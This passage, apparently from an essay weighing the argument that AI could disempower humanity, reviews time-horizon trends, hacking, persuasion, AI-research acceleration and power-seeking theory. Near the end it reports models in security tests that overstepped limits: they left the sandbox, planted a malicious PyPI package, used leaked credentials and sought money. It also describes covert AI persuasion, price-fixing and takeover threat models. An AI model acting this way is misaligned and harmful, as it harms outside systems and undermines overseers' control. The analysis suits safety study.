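Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, questioned using time as the measure because it ignores expertise. Multiplying two-digit numbers by hand and solving a simple differential equation both take a couple of minutes for people who know how, but far fewer people can solve the equation. Rein replied that leaving out expertise is partly the point, since models could solve olympiad problems that hardly anyone can but still struggled with errands only slightly harder than booking a flight. Rein suspects that task length tracks something like the number of actions a task requires, and so comes closer to measuring agency than a test of hard questions does.

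### The trend up to late 2026

From 2019 to 2025, the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months, which is a factor of 3.3 a year. Growth then sped up:

| Model | Date of estimate | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | at least 16 hours |
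| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about a work week |

The last row comes from Faisal (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* puts the latest doubling time at about 3.6 months, or a factor of ten a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on METR's January figures, had already estimated a tenfold yearly rate. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute spending and could no longer grow so fast, but growth had not slowed by November.

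Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast in January 2026 that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. Less than two months later, in Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, she called this forecast much too conservative. GPT-6 Astra's horizon of about a work week, or 40 hours, reached her 80th percentile a month before the end of the year.

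These estimates get less precise as the horizons get longer. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough for the model to fail. When METR added Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that set of tasks. Small decisions in the analysis also began to matter more. In March, METR (2026) fixed a mistake in its statistical model, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' by less. Enlarging the set of tasks in January had changed the estimates more, raising GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowering those of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% (METR, 2026).

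In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements with a suite that includes much longer tasks, so there are again tasks that the strongest models fail. But the human times for very long tasks are more often estimated than measured, because few people will spend weeks on a task for METR to time.

The growth rate seems more robust than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis including uncertainty about human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A consistent error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3, and counting people's failed attempts would raise every horizon by 28–47%. METR's strongest people may also have attempted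 the hardest tasks. This untested bias would make those tasks look shorter than they are and could change the doubling time itself.

Multiplying task length by the same factor may not always add the same amount of difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This flat stretch may have made progress up to 2024 look faster than it was. It doesn't explain the recent speed-up, which took place at time horizons above 30 minutes.

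If the horizon is now 40 hours and keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach 2,000 hours, or one work year, in about 20 months, in the middle of 2028. At the old rate of doubling every seven months, it would take until early 2030. Even if both growth rates are much too high, the horizon would still reach 2,000 hours well before Dung's deadline of 2100. The bigger uncertainty is which kinds of work the trend covers.

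### Why small gains in reliability lengthen tasks so much

A long task gives an agent many chances to go wrong. Suppose each step succeeds with probability p, whatever happened before, and a single error ruins the task. The agent then finishes n steps with probability p^n, the same arithmetic that made wholly correct 20-token answers appear so abruptly. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to find the number of steps H that a model completes with probability s:

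H = ln(s)/ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Steps finished with 50% probability | Steps finished with 80% probability |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Raising a model's accuracy on single steps from 99% to 99.9% makes the feasible task ten times longer, even though the gain looks trivial on a test of single steps. Benchmarks of short questions can therefore seem to level off while the length of feasible tasks keeps growing exponentially. The same could be true of loss, which improves less with each further tenfold increase in compute. Still, it is a little misleading to call the gain in accuracy small, because the model has to eliminate nine out of every ten errors. For the horizon to double every 3.6 months, the error rate has to halve every 3.6 months, and the formula doesn't cover how developers would achieve that.

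Sinha and colleagues tested how well models carry out long tasks, using one that needs almost no thought. The model gets a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. Each turn, it is given one of the words, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. All but the two smallest models did the first step almost perfectly, but the accuracy of even the best of these, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns. Larger models stayed accurate for much longer than smaller ones, although the task required no extra knowledge.

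Errors also became more frequent as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of a model's earlier answers to contain a chosen share of mistakes. Even with no mistakes in the record, accuracy was somewhat lower at turn 100 than at the start, so the length of the text alone reduced accuracy. Accuracy fell further when the record contained more mistakes, perhaps because a model trained to continue text continues a text full of errors with more errors. Making models larger didn't fix this.

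Models completed far more steps in a single turn when they could reason before answering. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 failed at even four steps, while R1, its reasoning version, managed more than 100. GPT-5 managed over 2,100, and the runner-up, Claude 4 Sonnet, managed 432. If errors were independent, GPT-5 would make one error in about 3,000 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet one in about 620. A difference of little more than a tenth of a percentage point in accuracy per step would then account for a fivefold difference in the number of steps completed.

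Errors at different steps can also depend on each other in a way that helps the model, because it can notice and fix earlier mistakes. A programmer who makes a mistake usually finds out when the program crashes, and an agent that runs its own code finds out the same way. If a model errs on 1% of steps but catches and repairs nine errors out of ten, it gets as far as a model that errs on 0.1% of steps and repairs none.

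METR's data don't fit a constant risk per step very well. With a constant risk, the 50% horizon is always 3.1 times the 80% horizon. For Mythos Preview, Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon* (2026) gives an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes, so the ratio is at least five. The table takes the 50% horizon as exactly 16 hours and compares the two curves:

| Time a person needs | Success with constant risk per step | Success on METR's type of curve |
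|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 99% | 97% |
| 1 hour | 96% | 91% |
| 16 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 40 hours | 18% | 32% |
| 160 hours | 0.1% | 13% |

The second curve is flatter, probably because tasks of the same length differ a lot in difficulty for an AI. A model with the flatter curve would finish a month of work more often than the simple formula suggests, but fail more often at a job that takes a person an hour. The unreliability on short tasks matters more for a plan that a single failure would ruin. Extending the flatter curve to 99% success gives a horizon of about four minutes. METR doesn't report that level because measuring it would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

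### Work that is harder to check

METR rejects the idea that its chart shows AI may soon replace much of the knowledge workforce, although Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes that people often share it to suggest this. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they have clear instructions and answers that a program can check. The people METR times are also new to each task, so an eight-hour horizon is closer to a freelancer's first day than to a day's work by someone who has been on the project for years. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but at very different levels, and agents did worse when people judged their work as a whole than when automatic tests scored it.

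Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives some evidence that the recent speed-up depends on this kind of checking. Epoch AI fitted eight types of curve to the earlier data on each of four measures of capability, to see which best predicted the later data. Progress had sped up on three of them: the ECI, METR's horizon on a logarithmic scale, and an index of mathematics benchmarks. The best description of each of these three was one straight line for ordinary models and a second for reasoning models, which started higher and rose two to three times as fast.

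The fourth measure, WeirdML's machine-learning puzzles, showed no acceleration. A model gets only five attempts at each puzzle and no outside tools, and developers haven't focused their recent reinforcement learning on such conditions. Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a modest speed-up. The other three measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works best because a computer can check the answers.

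METR's November update includes tasks that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. However, METR rated the designs from Opus 5.5 and similar models "borderline above the bar", while the best designs a year earlier were clearly below it. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its staff's work. None of the models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

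Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds a much larger gap in figures from inside OpenAI and Google. Naam estimates a model's 80% horizon from its ECI score and compares it with how the same model did on tasks that the companies' employees gave it. The estimate was 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. By these ratios, the 80% horizon in real use was about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 for Google, while the ECI-based estimates were more than six hours. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied.

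One objection to this comparison is that some of the work people give an agent is impossible. Suppose 15% of requests can't succeed, however short the task, because a file is missing or the idea is wrong. The agent must then succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. On the flatter curve above, that alone shortens an 80% horizon from about three hours to 36 minutes. This fivefold drop could explain part of the 33-fold gap, but not all of it. The remaining gap suggests that METR's horizon overstates what models can do reliably in an ordinary workplace.

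That weakens the evidence that AI abilities extend to domains such as military strategy, where nobody can check an answer quickly. It matters less for arguments about particular dangerous abilities, because an AI might work poorly as a colleague and still be superb at finding software flaws.

### Hacking and codebreaking

Dung lists hacking among the domains that confer power, and success is easy to check because an attack either works or doesn't. One of METR's hardest tasks in 2025 was to break a modified version of an old hashing algorithm, a method for turning a file into a short fingerprint. Published attacks on the original already existed, so solving the task meant choosing the right one and adapting it.

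*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) describes an attack that went further. It targeted HAWK, a digital signature scheme. Digital signatures let a computer verify who sent a message or a software update. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard that would resist quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and each extra bit doubles an attacker's work, so halving a strength of 128 bits, for example, would reduce the work from 2^128 operations to 2^64. Finding the attack took the model 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in usage.

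This is direct evidence of ability at or above specialist level on a problem that specialists had tried to solve. But it is only one success, and to calculate a success rate, researchers would need to know how many other schemes the model tried and failed to break, and how much the human partner contributed.

Breaking a scheme on paper is also only part of hacking. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the attack didn't give access to any real system. An intruder has to find a way into a particular network, avoid detection and stay inside long enough to get something of value. Models have done some of this unintentionally. Anthropic reports in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that Claude models broke into real outside systems during misconfigured security tests. Those systems' owners weren't expecting an attack by an AI, so the incidents are weak evidence of how models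 would fare against a well-guarded target.

### Persuasion

An AI could gain power without any technical attack by persuading people to send money, share passwords or vote for its preferred policy. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donation result is better evidence, because people can tell a researcher they have changed their minds without giving anything up.

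Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested a more secretive method in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026). In their experiment with 3,160 participants, a chatbot spent eight weeks covertly arguing against users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. This moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly.

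The two studies are consistent, since 21 points from one conversation is also a large effect, but they differ in their circumstances. A chatbot that waits for its subject to come up may get few chances to argue, and it can't press its point without revealing its aim. An AI with plans that people would oppose faces the same problem. It could argue openly for something harmless, but it would have to hide what it ultimately wanted, and the covert chatbot was much less persuasive.

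Even an effect of 1 point could let an AI company with a hundred million users shift a million votes, if the result carried over from an opinion on one economic policy to voting. But users might hear the other side from friends, newspapers and rival chatbots, and a referendum on handing control to AI would get more scrutiny than a charity appeal. Neither study tests whether AI can persuade people to give up something they badly want to keep.

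### AI research

Scientific research has the widest consequences of the domains on Dung's list, because AI that improves AI could raise ability in the others. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses this term for a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the research priorities and judge the results. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

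Many people expected choosing the right experiment to be the part of AI research that humans would keep doing longest. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested this skill in *TasteVal*, with eight open-ended AI research tasks. Each contestant, human or AI, designed experiments and drew conclusions, while the same coding agent ran everyone's experiments so that programming skill wouldn't decide the outcome. On each task, they compared Claude Opus 5.5 with the best attempt from a group of 24 recruited experts. Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently, and the efficiency of the best models had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

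In the same month, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. An internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. The company's new model scored above that trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organizational investment.

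Both results can be right, because a company does much more than choose small experiments. Suppose a third of a project's time goes on experiments that better choices would shorten by a factor of 2.3. Testing large models, waiting for chips and agreeing on what to build next would take as long as before, so the whole project would get only about 23% faster. A change that small is hard to spot on a capability index.

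Other evidence suggests a bigger effect. METR examined Anthropic's internal data in October 2026 and found that capabilities there had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a confidence interval from 1.3 to 3 times. Most of the speed-up was probably due to AI, according to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Google DeepMind's account also changed. By late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its leaders, was calling AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, as The News International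 reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

A doubling of speed does not necessarily lead to a runaway process. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) splits the feedback loop into three links: more capable AI does more research labor, more labor adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. Davidson takes METR's result as strong evidence for the first link. The result also counts against the view that a shortage of compute for experiments already prevents extra labor from helping. But that shortage could still limit progress later, and some new methods may only work at scales that companies can't reach without more chips. Davidson therefore came to see fully automated AI research soon as much more likely, but a runaway process after it as only moderately more likely.

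### Whether superior ability would be enough

Even if AI surpasses people in all these domains, Dung's first premise still depends on the sufficiency assumption, that such an AI would prevail when people resist. The tests provide little evidence for this because most of them have no opponent. HAWK's design stayed the same while the model looked for a flaw, and a failed idea used up only computing time. METR's agents get six attempts at each task, and an agent that succeeds half the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once.

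If an AI tried to take over a country's power grid and failed, people might shut it down. A plan with 20 stages, each with a 90% chance of escaping notice, has only about a 12% chance of escaping notice to the end. Other failures are less risky. Hackers constantly probe company networks without consequences, and they need to find only one weak point that the defenders left unprotected. A careful AI could try many easy, deniable attacks and put off the ones that might get it shut down.

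Defenders also learn from attacks. HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after Anthropic published the attack, as PostQuantum.com reported in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). The ability to find flaws can help whoever uses it first, which at present is usually the company that owns the model. Defenders also have physical resources. A test supplies the computer, data and tools, but an AI that designs a better weapon still needs a factory, materials and people willing to do the work, and it starts without any of them.

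Dung replies that an AI with superior ability would also have the speed, tirelessness and easy copying that he counts among AI's advantages. He also cites calls to give AI access to military equipment as a sign that people might hand over control voluntarily. An AI connected to the internet could spread copies of itself, so nobody could simply switch it off.

Most of these advantages are available to both sides. Defenders can also run fast, tireless copies, and they can run more of them as long as they own most of the chips. If an AI controls 1% of the world's computing power and equally capable systems on the other 99% work for its opponents, they can run 99 copies for each one it runs. Escaped copies also need powerful hardware, and its owner may notice the bill for running them.

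That calculation assumes that the defending systems are on humanity's side. Dung thinks several things would have to go right for an aligned AI to stop a misaligned one. Alignment would have to be fairly easy, and methods developed on weaker systems would have to work on dangerous ones. The first developer to build such an AI would have to be responsible, and its AI would have to be able to stop or defeat the others. If the defenders' systems are copies of the same misaligned model, or share its faults from similar training, adding more of these systems makes things worse.

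Dung's comparison with other mammals leaves out this kind of contest. The animals that humans overcame had no allies as intelligent as humans, and they couldn't inspect human minds or decide what tools people could have. People have all of these advantages with AI, at least at first. The comparison becomes more apt if they later give them up, for example by letting AI run the data centers, the factories and the monitoring of other AI. An AI in that position might need only modest superiority, while one confined to a few supervised servers might need far more than any test has measured.

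## Whether training on text prediction yields agents that seek power

To take over a power grid, an AI has to act, keep going when something fails, and have a goal that controlling the grid serves. Answering questions about power grids well isn't enough. The agency assumption is that the systems made possible by falling loss can do all this for as long as it takes. It isn't obvious why pretraining should produce systems that can do this, since it rewards a network only for predicting the next token.

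The word "agency" covers several properties, and loss tells us much more about some of them than about others:

| Property | Example | What lower loss could tell us |
|---|---|---|
| Representing agents | Predicting that a jealous character will open the letter | A good deal, because people's beliefs and aims shape what they write |
| Planning | Choosing a chess move by working out the replies to it | Something, because some text is hard to predict without planning |
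| Persistent goals | Working toward the same end next week, after interruptions | Very little, because the test text stays the same whatever the model is after |
| Competence at gaining power | Breaking into a bank, or talking its manager into opening the vault | Only what it tells us about difficult tasks in general |

Something can have one of these properties without the others. For example, a novelist represents a murderer's aims without sharing them, and a chess program plans well but has no goal once the game is over.

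### Why prediction calls for a model of the writer

In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) argues that a network trained only to predict text can learn to infer the writer's beliefs and goals and use them to continue the text.

Andreas demonstrates this with an imaginary encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of statements, a third believe a different set, and the rest believe both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each article is a list of ten statements by one author, with no label for the group that author belongs to. Andreas generated 10,000 articles and trained a small network to predict them.

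A network can lower its loss by inferring who wrote a text. Suppose there are two equally common types of author, each type believes its own set of ten statements, the sets don't overlap, and authors pick at random from the statements they believe. A network that doesn't use information about the author gives every statement a probability of 1/20, for a loss of 3.00 nats per statement. If the opening lines show that the author believes only the first set, a network that uses this information can give each statement in that set a probability of 1/10, which lowers its loss to 2.30 nats.

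A simple linear formula, applied to the internal state of Andreas's network partway through an article, identified the kind of author 98% of the time. When Andreas set the internal state to its average over one group's articles, the network wrote like a member of that group 89% of the time. But the network's articles contradicted each other just as the originals did, so the network as a whole had no consistent picture of the encyclopedia's world. Andreas concludes that it isn't an agent, although it can imitate one.

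Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, goes further and argues that predicting text can take more ability than writing it. The internet probably contains a list of numbers, each followed by its two prime factors. Someone who writes "15,251, 101, 151" can choose the primes and multiply them, but a network that reads from left to right sees 15,251 first and has to factor it to predict what follows. Similarly, a scientist can read a result off an instrument, but a network that predicts the paper has to predict the result. The training task therefore keeps rewarding greater ability even after the network surpasses the people who wrote the text.

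That ability would include some planning. To predict a strong player's move in an unfamiliar chess position, a network has to find good moves, either by searching or by some shortcut that achieves the same result.

The post's title claims more than this argument supports. One commenter objects that Yudkowsky shows only that the training task is prediction, which doesn't settle what kind of thing the trained network is. A task can also reward an ability that no network acquires, and Yudkowsky says GPT obviously won't predict the list when the primes are large.

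### Characters without a player

A network may model people without taking on their aims. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a language model as a simulator that can play any number of characters.

Shanahan and colleagues compare a chatbot's character to the object in a game of 20 questions. A user asks the chatbot to think of an object, but it doesn't settle on one. It gives answers that are consistent with each other, and when the user gives up, it names an object that fits them all. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot may name a different object. Shanahan and colleagues think that, in the same way, many characters fit the conversation so far, and each new line rules some of them out.

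On this account, a chatbot that threatens its user is playing a role, and the underlying simulator has no goals of its own that the threat could reveal. Many science fiction stories feature AI systems that attack people to protect themselves, so when a conversation starts to read like one of those stories, a threat becomes a more probable continuation.

The way pretraining works gives this view some support. Developers choose the training text in advance, and the network's predictions don't affect what comes next in it. A network therefore can't lower its loss by making the world more predictable, acquiring more computers or preventing anyone from switching it off. Lower loss also doesn't necessarily make the characters better at getting what they want. Ambitious villains in novels tend to overreach, and a better predictor predicts their mistakes more accurately.

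But Shanahan and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction matters less once a chatbot can send email or use other tools. A threatening email reaches its victim whether the sender has goals or is only playing a character who does. Their account also focuses on base models, while the leading systems of 2026 have been trained further with a great deal of reinforcement learning.

### What loss leaves open

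Loss can't show which of these views is right, because it depends only on the probabilities that a network gives to the tokens of a fixed text. Imagine two networks that give identical probabilities throughout the test. One has learned many regularities in how people write. The other has a goal of its own and predicts text accurately as a means to it. Their losses are equal, but they might behave very differently if given access to a bank account.

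As its loss falls, a network also tends to get better at playing many different characters. A model that gets better at continuing a tyrant's diary will probably also get better at continuing a nurse's. The prompt and the post-training determine which character the model plays for a user.

Training on prediction does not rule out goals. People have goals, and the Astral Codex Ten post *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues that if AI is a next-token predictor, then people are, in the same sense, predictors of what their senses will register next.

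### How a predictor comes to act

Developers turn a text predictor into an agent by adding software and reinforcement learning. The software gives the model a task and a list of tools, and the model writes a command. The software runs the command, adds the result to the text, and has the model continue. After a hundred rounds, the model may have fixed a bug or booked a holiday. Its goal persists even if the weights don't change, because the task description stays in the text, or in a summary when the text gets too long.

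Reinforcement learning does change the weights. In pretraining, the developer minimizes the loss on text that other people wrote. In reinforcement learning, the developer maximizes the average score of the model's own attempts:

average score = sum over all possible attempts of P(attempt) × score(attempt)

P(attempt) is the probability that the model makes that attempt. The model's early actions in an attempt now affect what happens later and how high it scores. In pretraining, its output has no such consequences.

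Suppose some training tasks need a tool that is missing. An attempt that reports the problem scores 0, while one that improvises has a 30% chance of succeeding and scoring 1. A model that improvises in half its attempts averages 0.15 on these tasks, and one that always improvises averages 0.30. Training will therefore make the model improvise more, even if the workaround breaks the rules, unless the scoring penalizes breaking them.

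The scaling laws for loss don't cover this step. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula has terms for parameters and training tokens, but none for tools, scoring rules or task length. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss but very different abilities. Reinforcement learning has its own scaling curves, but they predict a model's success rate, not how it will succeed.

Agents now succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a person a work week, so it is hard to doubt that they can plan. It is harder to tell what goals they have and whether those goals lead them to seek power.

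### Whether most goals favor power

Dung's fourth premise rests on instrumental convergence, the thesis that things like survival and resources are useful for almost any goal. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved theorems about a version of this idea. They define the power of a situation by how much an agent could achieve from it, averaged over the goals it might have. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives the definition in this form:

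Power(s) = ((1 − g)/g) × E[V(s) − R(s)]

Here s is the agent's situation, R(s) is the reward for being in it now, and V(s) is the total reward an agent could collect from there by acting perfectly. The discount rate g, between 0 and 1, reduces the value of later rewards. E is the average over possible reward functions, which stand for the agent's possible goals. The fraction at the front converts the total into a reward per step.

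Suppose an agent can either switch itself off permanently or enter a room and settle in any of three places. We assign the rewards 0, 1, 2 and 3 to the off state and the three places, in every possible order. Being off gets the highest reward in 6 of the 24 orders, so staying on is better in the other 18. The power of being off is 1.5, the average reward there. The power of being in the room is 2.75, the average reward of the best of the three places, because the agent can choose among them.

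Turner and colleagues show that in environments with symmetries like this one, at least half of the ways to rearrange the rewards favor keeping options open. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) raise this to at least three quarters for one of the original examples. They suggest that the share could be much higher in larger environments, and that perhaps only one reward function in a million makes dying immediately the best choice for Pac-Man.

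These results concern options and shutdown. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that such agents also tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

### Whether the argument reaches trained systems

The theorems count possible goals but don't measure how likely training is to produce each one. Thorstad illustrates the problem with his own values. He would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. He could also commit many other crimes against her, so most rearrangements of his values would rank some crime above helping her. That doesn't make him likely to commit one, because his values didn't come from a random rearrangement.

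He also shows that the count is easy to reverse. Suppose the designers replace the off state with a large set of connected, harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it can only count sheep. If there are nine of these states and three places in the room, one of the nine has the highest reward in three quarters of the arrangements. By the same reasoning, most agents would choose to count sheep forever. If that prediction is right, the danger has an easy fix. If it is wrong because a sensible agent would see that the nine states are nearly the same, then counting states is a poor way to predict what agents will do.

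An agent can also want power but refuse to use some means of getting it. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. An AI that set out to disempower humanity would have to care very little about the consequences for people, and the fact that power is useful doesn't show that an AI would care so little.

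In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow accepts for the sake of argument that a superintelligence's desires are random, but finds only three resulting biases: toward acts that leave less to chance, toward preserving its current desires, and toward choices that allow more choices later. None of these is a general drive to survive or acquire resources. For example, if an agent gets another choice each time it survives a round of Russian roulette, and the game ends when it declines to play, the bias toward more choices favors playing despite the risk of death.

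A bias can also be too weak to matter. Gallow points out that someone picking a number between one and a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is very unlikely to pick either. Even the bias toward preserving desires is open to dispute. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, which Helena Ward and Jen Semler co-wrote, argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

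Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds at least some truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal. But he thinks the claim may not predict much, since an agent's options can't always be ranked by how much power they give. For example, controlling a newspaper and controlling a shipyard are useful for different things.

These objections are strong against the claim that almost any goal would lead an AI to disempower humanity, but weaker against the worry that training could teach agents to seek power. Developers train agents on many tasks in which money, access or extra time would help, rather than choosing goals at random. An agent could learn a general habit of acquiring such things because doing so raised its score. Gallow sets trained desires aside and calls for empirical work on which desires AI systems are likely to have.

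Thorstad is fairly optimistic about training, partly because language models understand morality and instructions well. He asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumors to speed up its research. It said no and gave sensible moral reasons. But such an answer is weak evidence of how a model would act. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 fixed prices during a business evaluation after describing price-fixing as unethical.

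### Stated wishes for power

Some of the best-known early evidence of power-seeking also came from models' answers to questions. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Perez and colleagues used language models to write many test questions, then put the questions to models of different sizes. Larger models' answers expressed a stronger desire to acquire resources and preserve their goals. Training models with more reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgments of a model's answers, made their answers express a stronger desire to avoid being shut down.

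Those models were far weaker than today's, and the result is mainly of historical interest. Either account of prediction can explain it. Larger models may be better at expressing goals they have or, if they only play characters, at giving the answers that readers of science fiction would expect from an AI. To tell which account is right, researchers need to see what models do when they can act.

### The security-test break-ins of 2026

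The four break-ins that Anthropic assessed in September 2026 are evidence of this kind, though nobody had planned them as tests of power-seeking. They happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice computer and find a hidden piece of information (the flag). The models were told that there was no internet access, but a setup mistake had left it open. Each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

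In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 put a malicious package on PyPI, where Python programmers get most of the software they install. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials that one of them leaked to get into a security company's database. To upload the package, the model had needed an email account, and signing up for one required a phone number. It looked for money to buy a number, failed to get any, and eventually found a free email service.

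The search for money is a small example of instrumental convergence, because money would have helped the model reach its goal of finding the flag. But the model was looking for money to buy a particular thing, and it found another way to get that thing. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that it tried to build up a reserve.

In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three of the cases. At the time, the company considered them closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because the models often described the internet as a simulation. The September assessment is more critical, finding that models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and were reckless, meaning they kept pursuing the task even when this could cause harm.

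Anthropic tested this by rerunning Mythos 5 from just before it committed to uploading the package. When researchers added signs that the internet was real, the model acknowledged that possibility in about 88% of runs, up from about 11%. It still went outside the exercise in about 45% of runs, roughly as often as before. But an unambiguous statement that it was connected to a live host on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route.

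After a reminder to stay within the scope of its task, Mythos 5 stopped immediately in 90% of runs if the reminder came just before its next action, but in only 40% if it had taken three more turns since the reminder. A system that wanted access for its own sake would have little reason to obey. Mythos 5 usually obeyed a recent reminder, so its behavior looks more like persistence in an assigned task than a separate desire for power.

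The other cases also fit this interpretation. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon the exercise when it could no longer reach its target, and tried seven more times later. An internal research model stopped its attack once it realized the target was real, but it usually continued when researchers reran that part. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that it was attacking a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because its name matched the fictional target's.

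In the four cases, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned tasks, no coordination with other agents and no attempt to conceal what the models had done. But what the models wrote may not all be reliable. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 27% of its answers when researchers described a question as a private note, compared with 13% otherwise. The assessment of the Opus 4.6 case is preliminary, and Anthropic was judging its own models, though it has arranged for METR to investigate independently.

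The UK AI Security Institute reported a separate incident in August, which the finding about concealment doesn't cover. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a security test, and the model took a series of unauthorized actions.

The assessment includes some evidence that post-training affects how recklessly a model pursues its task. Anthropic compared Mythos 5 with a version that had split off midway through reinforcement learning and then received more training in appropriate behavior. Some of this training used impossible tasks and rewarded the model only for accepting failure. The version with more of this training averaged about 2.8 on a 1-to-10 scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, and Mythos 5 averaged about 4.1. Both came from the same base model, so pretraining loss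 can't explain the difference.

More capable models aren't necessarily more reckless, either. In simulations of the exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, while the newer and more capable Mythos 5.1 did so in 33%. Both rates are probably overestimates, because the AI system running the simulations was trying to provoke bad behavior. The models could also have guessed that they were in a simulation.

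A better test of power-seeking would give a model the chance to acquire something its task didn't require, or to keep its access after finishing. The break-ins are weak evidence about either, because Mythos 5 was still preparing another package when its session ran out of time. They do show that models can pursue a goal for many hours and get around a series of obstacles. That supports the agency assumption for tasks lasting about a day, though taking power from humanity could require months.

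A model that pursues a task recklessly could still be dangerous without seeking power for its own sake. A model looking for a flag needed only an email account and access to a few computers. If a much more capable model had a task that was easier to complete with control of a power grid, the same recklessness could lead it to try to take control of the grid.

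## What unpredictable abilities do to the disempowerment argument

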